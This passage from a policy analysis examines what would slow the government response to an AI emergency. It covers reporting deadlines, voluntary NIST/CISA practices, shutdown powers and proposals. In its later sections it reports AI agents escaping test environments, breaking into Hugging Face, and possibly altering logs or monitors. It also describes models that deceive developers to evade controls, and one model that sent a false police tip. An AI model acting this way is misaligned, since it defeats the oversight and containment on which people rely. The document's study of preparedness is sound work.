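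In one version, students who did not know the ending gave the British a 33.8 percent chance of victory, while those who read that the British had won put it at 57.2 percent. Fischhoff made 24 such comparisons, and knowing the outcome raised its estimated probability every time, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. When he told other students to answer as if they did not know the ending, the average effect was still 9.2 points. Knowing the ending also changed which facts students considered important, and something similar may happen when an inquiry sorts through old cables.

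Attempts to replicate the experiments have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a replication database, lists one success (a 2021 study with 890 participants) and two failures (from 2024 and 2025). The size of the effect is therefore uncertain, but it would be unwise to assume investigators are immune to it.

Fischhoff found that learning an outcome about doubled, on average, the odds people assigned to it, so halving an investigator's odds roughly corrects for hindsight. If an investigator now thinks Monday's reports made a serious levee breach 80 percent likely, or odds of 4 to 1, the correction gives 2 to 1, or 67 percent, which is still far above a threshold of 2 percent. But if the investigator thinks the Phoenix memo had a 2 percent chance of pointing to a real plot, the same correction lowers it to 1 percent, and a costly response no longer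 looks justified. The criticism of the operations center therefore holds up much better after the correction than criticism of the people who overlooked the memo.

Officials also saw some of these problems before September 11. Mary Jo White called the wall dangerous in 1995. In 1998, Clarke ran an exercise in which terrorists filled a Learjet with explosives and flew it toward Washington. Pentagon officials said they could send fighters from Langley but would have to ask the President for rules of engagement, and they had no mechanism for doing so. The exercise ended without a clear solution, and on September 11 officials faced much the same problem.

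This evidence is biased, because investigators look for ignored warnings only after a disaster. Many other officials must have complained about rules that never did any harm. The early complaints still show that people could recognize the wall and the missing rules of engagement as problems at the time.

### Would the same mechanisms appear in successful responses?

The choice of cases is a more serious problem. All of them involve some kind of failure, and a habit that is common in failures may be just as common in successes. If nine out of ten failed responses had to wait for a manager's approval, but so did nine out of ten successful ones, the wait would explain very little about why the others failed. The official inquiries could not settle this, because each of them set out to explain a disaster.

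Comparisons within each crisis offer a partial answer. Boston's controllers called the military directly, while Cleveland's offered to but did not. The Coast Guard and FEMA can be compared because they belonged to the same department and faced the same storm. The best comparison is of the University of Washington's virology laboratory just before and just after the FDA relaxed its rule, because little else had changed.

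Other comparisons are less convincing because the faster responders had other advantages. Coast Guard crews had their own helicopters and could start work without hiring anyone, while FEMA had to find buses through another department and a contractor. South Korea had been through a deadly MERS outbreak five years before COVID-19.

The same mechanisms sometimes did no harm or even helped. Hesitation over the shoot-down order may have saved a medical helicopter. Requiring authorization for antibody tests from the start could have kept many bad ones off the market. The cases can therefore show that a mechanism caused delay, but not how often it does so or whether removing it would do more good than harm.

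### Structures or people?

Political and institutional incentives may also influence whom or what an inquiry blames. The bipartisan 9/11 Commission could more easily agree to blame the organization of government than to blame a president from either party. During the Katrina investigations, Homeland Security officials had the opposite incentive, because blaming FEMA's director, Michael Brown, would deflect blame from their department. Fischhoff argues that condemning people for mistakes they make in fallible systems is unfair and self-defeating unless the systems are also fixed. He also describes how hindsight led people to blame Admiral Kimmel, the Navy's commander at Pearl Harbor, for missing signals that were buried in noise.

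Comparing how the same people performed under different arrangements helps separate the two explanations. Stephen Lindstrom had helped create a successful flu test in a better-prepared CDC laboratory before he led work on the COVID-19 kit. The FAA's Command Center grounded the nation's aircraft on its own authority but left the request for fighters to others that same morning. In both cases, the arrangement seems to have mattered more than the people. Carelessness is also a poor explanation when many people make the same mistake, as when dozens of people at the CIA read about the suspects' travel and none of them made sure that the FBI knew.

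However, none of the eight mechanisms explains well why FEMA took 36 hours to order the buses Brown had promised. Poor leadership remains the best available explanation.

Some of the mechanisms hold up better against these objections than others. The evidence is strongest for rules that people read too strictly and for emergency rules that add steps, because investigators could compare the written rules with what people did. The evidence is also strong for the lack of a clear owner, which delayed action again in 2009 after the government had made information much easier to share. Katrina provides good evidence that waiting to be asked causes delay, since FEMA had the power to send help without a request and some of its staff eventually used it. The case against waiting for confirmation is narrower and applies mainly when the first step is as easy as a phone call. Information that nobody had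 a duty to share clearly caused delay, but the evidence for why people kept it to themselves comes partly from their own later explanations. Dependence on a single supplier was plainly damaging in 2020, though one case cannot show how common the problem is. The routine queue is the most doubtful of the eight, because many items in a queue look urgent only after something has gone wrong.

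## Which mechanisms would slow the response to an AI emergency

In early December 2026, no single federal body was responsible for directing the response to an AI emergency. A White House task force was working out how companies should report incidents, the main federal guidance was voluntary, and California's reporting deadlines had been in force for less than a year.

An AI emergency could be a loss of control, in which an AI system operates outside anyone's control and is difficult or impossible to rein in. It could also begin with criminals or a foreign government using AI agents to attack hospitals or power companies. The two might look the same for the first few hours, so officials need arrangements that work before they know which one they face.

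### Who would lead

President Trump announced the task force, the Super Intelligence Force, in early October after meeting leaders of the largest AI companies (CBS News, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*, 2026). Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it (Stan, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, 2026). Its charter, adopted on October 15, gives it until February 12, 2027, to settle how the government should handle advanced AI, which the administration now prefers to call "super intelligence." The group also asked the President's science advisers for a report on AI risks, including "model control and accountability" (Gold, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, 2026).

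Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, is designing the system companies will use to warn the government of breaches, hacks and other problems. The task force's leaders said they would not tolerate "delayed notification", but Stan reports that they did not discuss new laws or rules at their first meeting. Trump has called the accord that AI executives signed in September "morally binding". According to *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026), the vice president praised working with the companies instead of regulating them.

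A task force that makes policy is not a lead agency, so if an AI agent broke into a hospital's network tomorrow, the 2016 directive on cyberattacks would presumably still divide the response between the Justice Department and the Department of Homeland Security. That division suits an attack by a foreign hacker better than one by a company's own test model, because the company would be both a suspect and the only organization able to switch the model off. Disaster law is also an awkward fit. The President could declare an emergency under the Stafford Act, but a blackout caused by an AI system might not meet the act's narrower definition of a "major disaster".

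The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 set three main tasks for incident response. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) was to work with industry to include AI in response teams' standards, practices and equipment. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) was to revise its playbooks so that agencies' security chiefs would consult AI specialists. Defense, homeland security and intelligence officials were to encourage sharing of information about weaknesses in AI systems.

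NIST has been slow to do its part. In May 2026, Raunak and Cihon's *AI Incident Management* (2026) was still "sketching the problem space", as its subtitle put it. It separated attacks on AI systems from harm that AI systems cause, and proposed a workstream for each. NIST's report on the workshop where they spoke, *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), came out in November, more than 15 months after the Action Plan. The report still lists clarifying the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users as future work.

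### The ten voluntary practices

Officials moved faster after the summer's break-ins. On October 16, NIST, CISA and the NSA published ten practices for companies that train or test AI agents. Hale (2026), in *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents*, notes that the practices particularly concern unreleased models and models with reduced safeguards. The OpenAI prototype that did most of the hacking in July fits that description. The table groups the practices by stage and lists the delay each group could shorten.

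| Stage | Practices | Delay they could shorten |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Technical controls; 2. Readiness of staff and organization | Deciding, carrying out |
| Detect | 3. Monitoring for unexpected activity; 4. Testing and securing the monitors | Noticing |
| Respond | 5. Collecting and analyzing evidence; 6. Shutting down undesired activity | Deciding, carrying out |
| Recover | 7. Strengthening containment before agents resume work | None directly, but it could prevent a second incident |
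| Report | 8. Coordinating with affected parties; 9. Notifying the government; 10. Informing the public | Passing on |

*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026) may be most useful for its definitions. A "control incident" occurs when agents take significant, uninstructed actions that compromise the limits their operator set, even if nobody outside the company is harmed. A "near-miss" creates a foreseeable or imminent risk of such an incident. The message board that OpenAI's responders found on June 27 would probably have met one of these definitions, but OpenAI says behavior like this did not always fit its own categories.

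The document also recommends drills, ways for outsiders to report problems to a company, and systems to block or terminate agents quickly. But it leaves each company to set its own severity scores and lists a common scoring system as future work.

### What companies must report, and when

Several laws set deadlines, but their clocks start at different moments.

| Rule | Deadline | What starts the clock | Status in early December 2026 |
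|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Discovery | In force since January 1, 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | 72 hours | The developer determines that an incident occurred | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |
| European Union's AI Act | "Without undue delay"; a voluntary code allows 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Under the code, the developer learns that its model was involved | Duty since August 2025, enforceable since August 2026 |
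| US law on cyberattacks against critical infrastructure | 72 hours | The victim reasonably believes an attack occurred | Passed in 2022; not yet in effect in September 2026 |

The European code sets a two-day limit for reporting serious disruption of critical infrastructure and a five-day limit for reporting a serious cybersecurity breach. Creating a reporting duty can itself take years. More than four years after Congress passed the American cyberattack law, Poireault (2026), in *US*, reported that important details remained uncertain.

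California's reports go to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The law requires the office to review them and lets it forward them to the federal government, but sets no deadline for either (text reproduced by Counsel Stack). According to CalMatters (2025), the public cannot obtain the reports through records requests, and the versions lawmakers see may omit trade secrets. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* finds it unclear what consequences a report would have. A report could therefore arrive on time and wait at the office while the agencies able to help remained unaware of it.

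### California's deadline and the July break-in

SB 53 probably did not require OpenAI to report the Hugging Face break-in at all. The law defines a "critical safety incident" as one of four things:

- Someone gains unauthorized access to a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, or changes or steals them, and death or injury results.
- A catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm.
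- Loss of control of a model causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

According to *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does*, a catastrophic risk involves death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The July break-in injured nobody and did far less damage than that. The fourth category is arguable, since the test was of hacking and not of deception. But an agent can evade a control without deceiving anyone, and OpenAI could have denied that the episode showed a higher risk of catastrophe. OpenAI could not have used the model's unreleased status as an excuse, because the law covers internal use and requires large developers to send the state summaries of the catastrophic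 risks they find in it.

The agents first took data from Hugging Face on July 11. If the incident had qualified, the legal deadline for reporting it would have depended on what counted as discovery.

| Event treated as discovery | California's deadline | Deadline under a 72-hour rule like New York's |
|---|---|---|
| About May 26: a team notices agents on the internet | About June 10 | About May 29 |
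| June 27: responders find the message board | July 12 | June 30 |
| July 19: an alert leads staff to stop the test | August 3 | July 22 |
| July 20: staff find Hugging Face's credentials | August 4 | July 23 |

On the last reading, OpenAI could lawfully have waited until August 4 to report, 24 days after the agents took the data and two weeks after its public admission. A California State Assembly analysis described the bill's deadline as 15 days from the incident, which would have been July 26. The law's wording about discovery would therefore have added nine days.

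The event that starts the clock matters more than the number of days allowed. Moving discovery from July 20 to June 27 brings California's deadline forward by 23 days, while shortening the reporting period from 15 days to 72 hours brings it forward by 12. A clock that starts at discovery also puts no pressure on a company to look for incidents. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes an Anthropic model that sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic detected it in late September and told the police in early October. The company would have met a 15-day deadline, had one applied, but the police complained of a delay of about two months.

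### Mechanisms that would probably get worse

Most of the early evidence about a loss of control would be inside a private company, so people would be more likely to withhold it. The CIA and the FBI at least answered to the same president, while a developer has trade secrets and its own legal position to protect. Hoefer points out that a candid account of what failed and what engineers knew could be as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to anyone trying to prevent the next incident. California's suit against OpenAI gives other companies reason to worry.

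Even so, companies have started to share more. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) found no published framework at Anthropic for reporting serious incidents. By October 2026, Anthropic had told the government that one of its models had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website. On December 2, the White House's cyber office, the NSA and CISA said that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in use (Robinson, 2026, *NSA, CISA and the White House cyber office say AI firms disclosed*). But a company can disclose a research discovery more easily than a loss of control over its own model, so these cases are weak evidence of how quickly a company would report the most serious incidents.

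Company lawyers could also read rules too strictly, as FBI analysts did before September 11. The analysts had more reason to fear sharing too much than too little, and a lawyer might feel the same way about filing a report. If the law allows 15 days, a company can wait until the fifteenth without breaking any rule, but reporting earlier exposes it to questions before it has the answers. Clear legal protection for early, incomplete reports would reduce this fear, though too much protection could let a negligent company escape responsibility.

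Responsibility would be less clear than in the earlier crises. During Katrina, officials argued over who should do what, but they at least had a response plan that named a coordinating agency. An AI emergency could involve the developer, the cloud provider, the customer whose agent misbehaved, the Justice Department, CISA, NIST, the Super Intelligence Force and several states. Each could reasonably believe that another was dealing with it.

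Waiting for confirmation may become the most dangerous habit. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a 2025 RAND study by Somani, Friedman and colleagues, found no agreement on the best warning signs and no clear threshold at which an incident should trigger an emergency response. It also warns that models may behave differently in tests than in use. During Katrina, a second source could settle whether a levee had broken, but in an AI emergency that source might be a log or monitoring tool that the AI agents could alter or suppress, as some of OpenAI's agents could.

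Delay also does more harm when events move quickly. In a hypothetical case where an AI system has copied itself onto 10 machines and the number doubles every 6 hours, it would be on 160 machines after 24 hours and 40,960 after 72 hours. Fifteen days of doubling would require far more machines than exist. Real growth would be slower, because defenders would remove some copies and others would fail. Even so, reporting deadlines measured in days are much too slow to start a response to the current incident, though they can assist an investigation or help prevent the next one.

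Responders would also depend more on a single supplier, because normally only the developer has the logs and the people who understand the model. Somani and colleagues found that detection relies on developers' own tests and monitoring, with limited checking by outsiders. Chris Painter, the president of the research group METR, told Congress in October that because of the volume of data, companies depend almost entirely on AI systems to watch the models they test (Johnson, 2026, *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*). If the monitor and the monitored model came from the same company and shared a weakness, both could fail at once. The federal guidance warns against relying only on AI monitors and encourages companies to use outside auditors, but an auditor without current access would start the emergency knowing very little.

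### Mechanisms that would change less or shrink

Urgent reports could still end up in routine queues, particularly at a state office that receives them only occasionally. The problem could be smaller inside companies, because software can sort alerts around the clock and pause an AI agent before anyone reads a report. This works only if the company has decided in advance which alerts should pause the agent.

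Emergency rules that add steps are a smaller problem for now, mainly because few exist for AI. The October guidance could lead to one. Johnson reports that it recommends company executives be more personally involved in decisions to pause or restart a project, after hearing about the risks. Requiring their approval to restart is sensible, but if staff also had to find an executive before pausing, they would face a smaller version of the delay caused by the hijack protocol. Staff could avoid this by stopping the agents first and informing the executive afterward. Future laws could add more steps. If Congress required government approval before a developer changed a powerful model, it would need an exception for urgent repairs, or the rule could delay them as FDA rules delayed hospitals' COVID-19 tests.

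Waiting for a request for help would cause less delay at the start of an AI emergency, because a developer can stop its own model and federal investigators can open a case without a governor's request. The delay would return once the harm reached the public. If an attack closed hospitals in three states, the hospitals would ask their states for help and the states would ask Washington, as they did during Katrina. CISA also generally helps private companies only with their consent, and a company that did not know it had been attacked, or was embarrassed about it, might not ask.

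Responders would also have more trouble knowing where to send help. After Katrina, buses had to reach the Superdome, but a compromised program might run on rented computers in several countries. The AI Action Plan mentions "fly-away kits", portable equipment for response teams. These would be useful at a damaged power plant, but less useful to a developer whose engineers could not tell where their model was running.

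### Switching the system off

Institutions would have one great advantage that they lacked against Hurricane Katrina and COVID-19, because a developer can stop a model that runs on its own servers. The largest models also need many specialized chips, and most of these are in data centers whose owners and locations the suppliers know. Shutting down such a system could be as familiar and reversible as Ben Sliney's order to land every aircraft.

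The switch may be slow, as it was at OpenAI in July. A company can act quickly only if it knows everywhere a model runs and which credentials the model holds. The October guidance therefore tells companies to find and restrict any channel through which agents could copy a model's weights or run a model unmonitored. According to Johnson, the guidance also calls for "shut down policies" that set in advance when to take a model or a test offline.

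Switching off one company's servers would not stop copies running elsewhere. Anyone can run a model whose weights are public, and Somani and colleagues note that people can modify such models with little oversight. They also warn that containment may fail if an AI system gains significant control over resources before anyone detects the risk. Being able to switch off servers therefore helps most in the first hours and stops helping if the system spreads, so delays in noticing the problem and deciding what to do are especially harmful.

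Shutting down an AI system can also harm people. Japan's AI Safety Institute (Japan AISI) warns that an organization that can't tell how far an AI incident has spread may suspend far more of its systems than necessary. Weak evidence can justify stopping an experimental test, since this delays the developer's work. But officials should want stronger evidence or a backup before they stop a model that hospitals use to schedule treatment, because that could hurt patients.

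It is less clear when the government could order a shutdown. The Communications Act of 1934 lets the President close or take over communications facilities in a war or under threat of war, but Congress wrote it for telephones and radio, and applying it to a data center would likely prompt a lawsuit. A company would probably cooperate in an obvious emergency, but it might refuse if it doubted the evidence and would lose millions of dollars an hour by complying.

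### Proposals and exercises

The main proposals try to settle some of these questions beforehand. In *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024), Akash Wasil and colleagues examined whether the federal government could detect and respond to three threats: an AI system escaping control, a foreign actor stealing a model's weights, and users getting around a model's safeguards to develop biological weapons. They drew on counterterrorism and pandemic planning, where officials prepare for threats without knowing their exact form or timing. Two of the three scenarios begin with people misusing AI, so the case for their plan does not depend on an AI system being likely to escape control.

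Somani and colleagues, who concentrated on loss of control, recommended that governments and developers agree on a definition and criteria for detecting it, that companies practice their procedures for escalating a warning, and that governments consider mandatory reporting and create safe channels for employees to raise concerns. The October guidance defines a control incident, but there is still no threshold for an emergency.

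*Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (2025), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, recommended making NIST's AI center the lead for AI risks across the government and giving it enough money to do the job. It also proposed regular exercises with companies, contingency plans, and preparations for mandatory testing and information sharing in case voluntary arrangements failed. The administration instead created a task force under the director of national intelligence. Clayton's position may give him more influence over other departments, but NIST's center has specialists who already work on the problem. CNAS also warned that most technical expertise remains in a handful of companies.

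A proposal from Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behavior, is the most specific about what should start the clock. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) would work in three phases:

1. Before releasing an advanced system, its developer writes a "national security case", an argument that the system does not pose such a threat. Anything that later weakens a claim in that argument counts as an incident.
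2. The developer tells a government agency within 24 hours of discovering an incident, and the agency coordinates containment if necessary.
3. The agency can demand information about the incident and require other developers to strengthen their security.

This approach could shorten the wait for confirmation, because an event would not have to cause harm or prove a model dangerous before somebody reported it. Suppose OpenAI had filed a case for its tests claiming that "agents cannot reach the internet". The observation in late May would have contradicted that claim, and the agency would have heard about it within a day, six weeks before the break-in. The proposal covers systems before deployment, though, so regulators would have to extend it to models that a company only tests or uses internally. It would also work badly if developers wrote claims too vague for any event to clearly contradict.

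*Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) reviews how useful four regulatory instruments and companies' voluntary initiatives in China would be in an emergency, and compares them with practices elsewhere. An AI system that spread abroad would need a response in several countries, and CNAS recommends working out incident response with foreign governments, including adversaries.

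Exercises have produced little public evidence about speed. CISA ran two with AI companies in 2024 and used them to write a voluntary playbook for sharing information about attacks on AI systems. In-Q-Tel (IQT), a nonprofit that invests in technology for American intelligence agencies, has run others, including one in which a data scientist finds bias in a tool that officials are using to check a politically explosive video. IQT's *AI Incident Response Guidebook* (2026) concludes that few organizations are prepared for AI failures. That is plausible, but IQT promotes the guidebook as a remedy, and its summary gives no measurements. Organizers would learn more if they timed each of the four delays, used the real duty officers instead of their bosses, and cut off some of the tools those officers expected to use. The exercise would also have to lead to changes, which Richard Clarke's 1998 exercise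 with the Learjet did not.

### False alarms, emergency powers and the wrong plan

Faster reporting could overwhelm officials with reports. According to Johnson, many researchers at AI companies think agents may have escaped from test environments hundreds or even thousands of times over the summer of 2026. If 1,000 escapes occurred in three months and each required a report, an agency would receive about 11 reports a day. Apollo Research acknowledges that a narrow definition would miss threats, a broad one would create unnecessary work, and a complicated one would take longer to apply while the harm continued.

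Companies could reduce the load by sending most near-misses through a routine channel. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) distinguishes routine exchanges of safety information from formal reports to a government body. Urgent calls could be reserved for events that were still under way or had reached someone else's systems. That rule would have covered the break-in at Hugging Face, but perhaps not the message board, so officials would still need someone to look for patterns in the routine exchanges.

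A more serious objection to emergency powers is that a government that can quickly shut down AI systems could also shut down a critic's company or a service that protesters rely on. Acting quickly also leaves a court or Congress less time to object. The law could limit each order to named systems and a few days, and require a judge's approval to extend it. This would preserve most of the benefit, since the first days matter most. Officials could still abuse a short order if they could keep renewing it on new grounds. The voluntary approach avoids this danger but depends on the company agreeing that there is an emergency.

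Some security experts doubt that AI needs special plans, arguing in *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable* (Johnson, 2026) that organizations can largely control the threat with established security measures. CISA's November 30 alert, *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026), partly supports them. It reports many incidents in which attackers used AI agents against federal agencies, state and local governments and critical infrastructure. The agents let attackers work faster and on a larger scale, but did not introduce new techniques or targets. CISA therefore recommends familiar measures: installing security updates, limiting which systems are exposed to the internet and requiring strong authentication.

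Those measures would make many AI emergencies smaller, and an elaborate plan for a runaway system could divert money from patching hospital computers. But ordinary security measures don't establish who may stop a developer's model or who must notify its victims. Nick Leiserson of the Institute for Security and Technology urged Congress to "shore up our institutions" when he testified to two House subcommittees about AI-enabled cyberattacks (Leiserson (2026), in *Upheaval, Action, Leadership*), so people concerned mainly with human attackers can also worry about institutional weaknesses.

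A detailed plan can also make a response worse if it describes the wrong threat, as the hijack protocol and the Hurricane Pam plans did. An AI plan might assume that the developer is honest, that its monitoring works, or that the model is still on its servers. Officials can guard against this by practicing the same emergency repeatedly, dropping a different assumption each time. Some preparations would help in every version, such as a current list of duty officers who can stop a model, a way to reach them outside the affected network, and log copies that the AI agents cannot alter.
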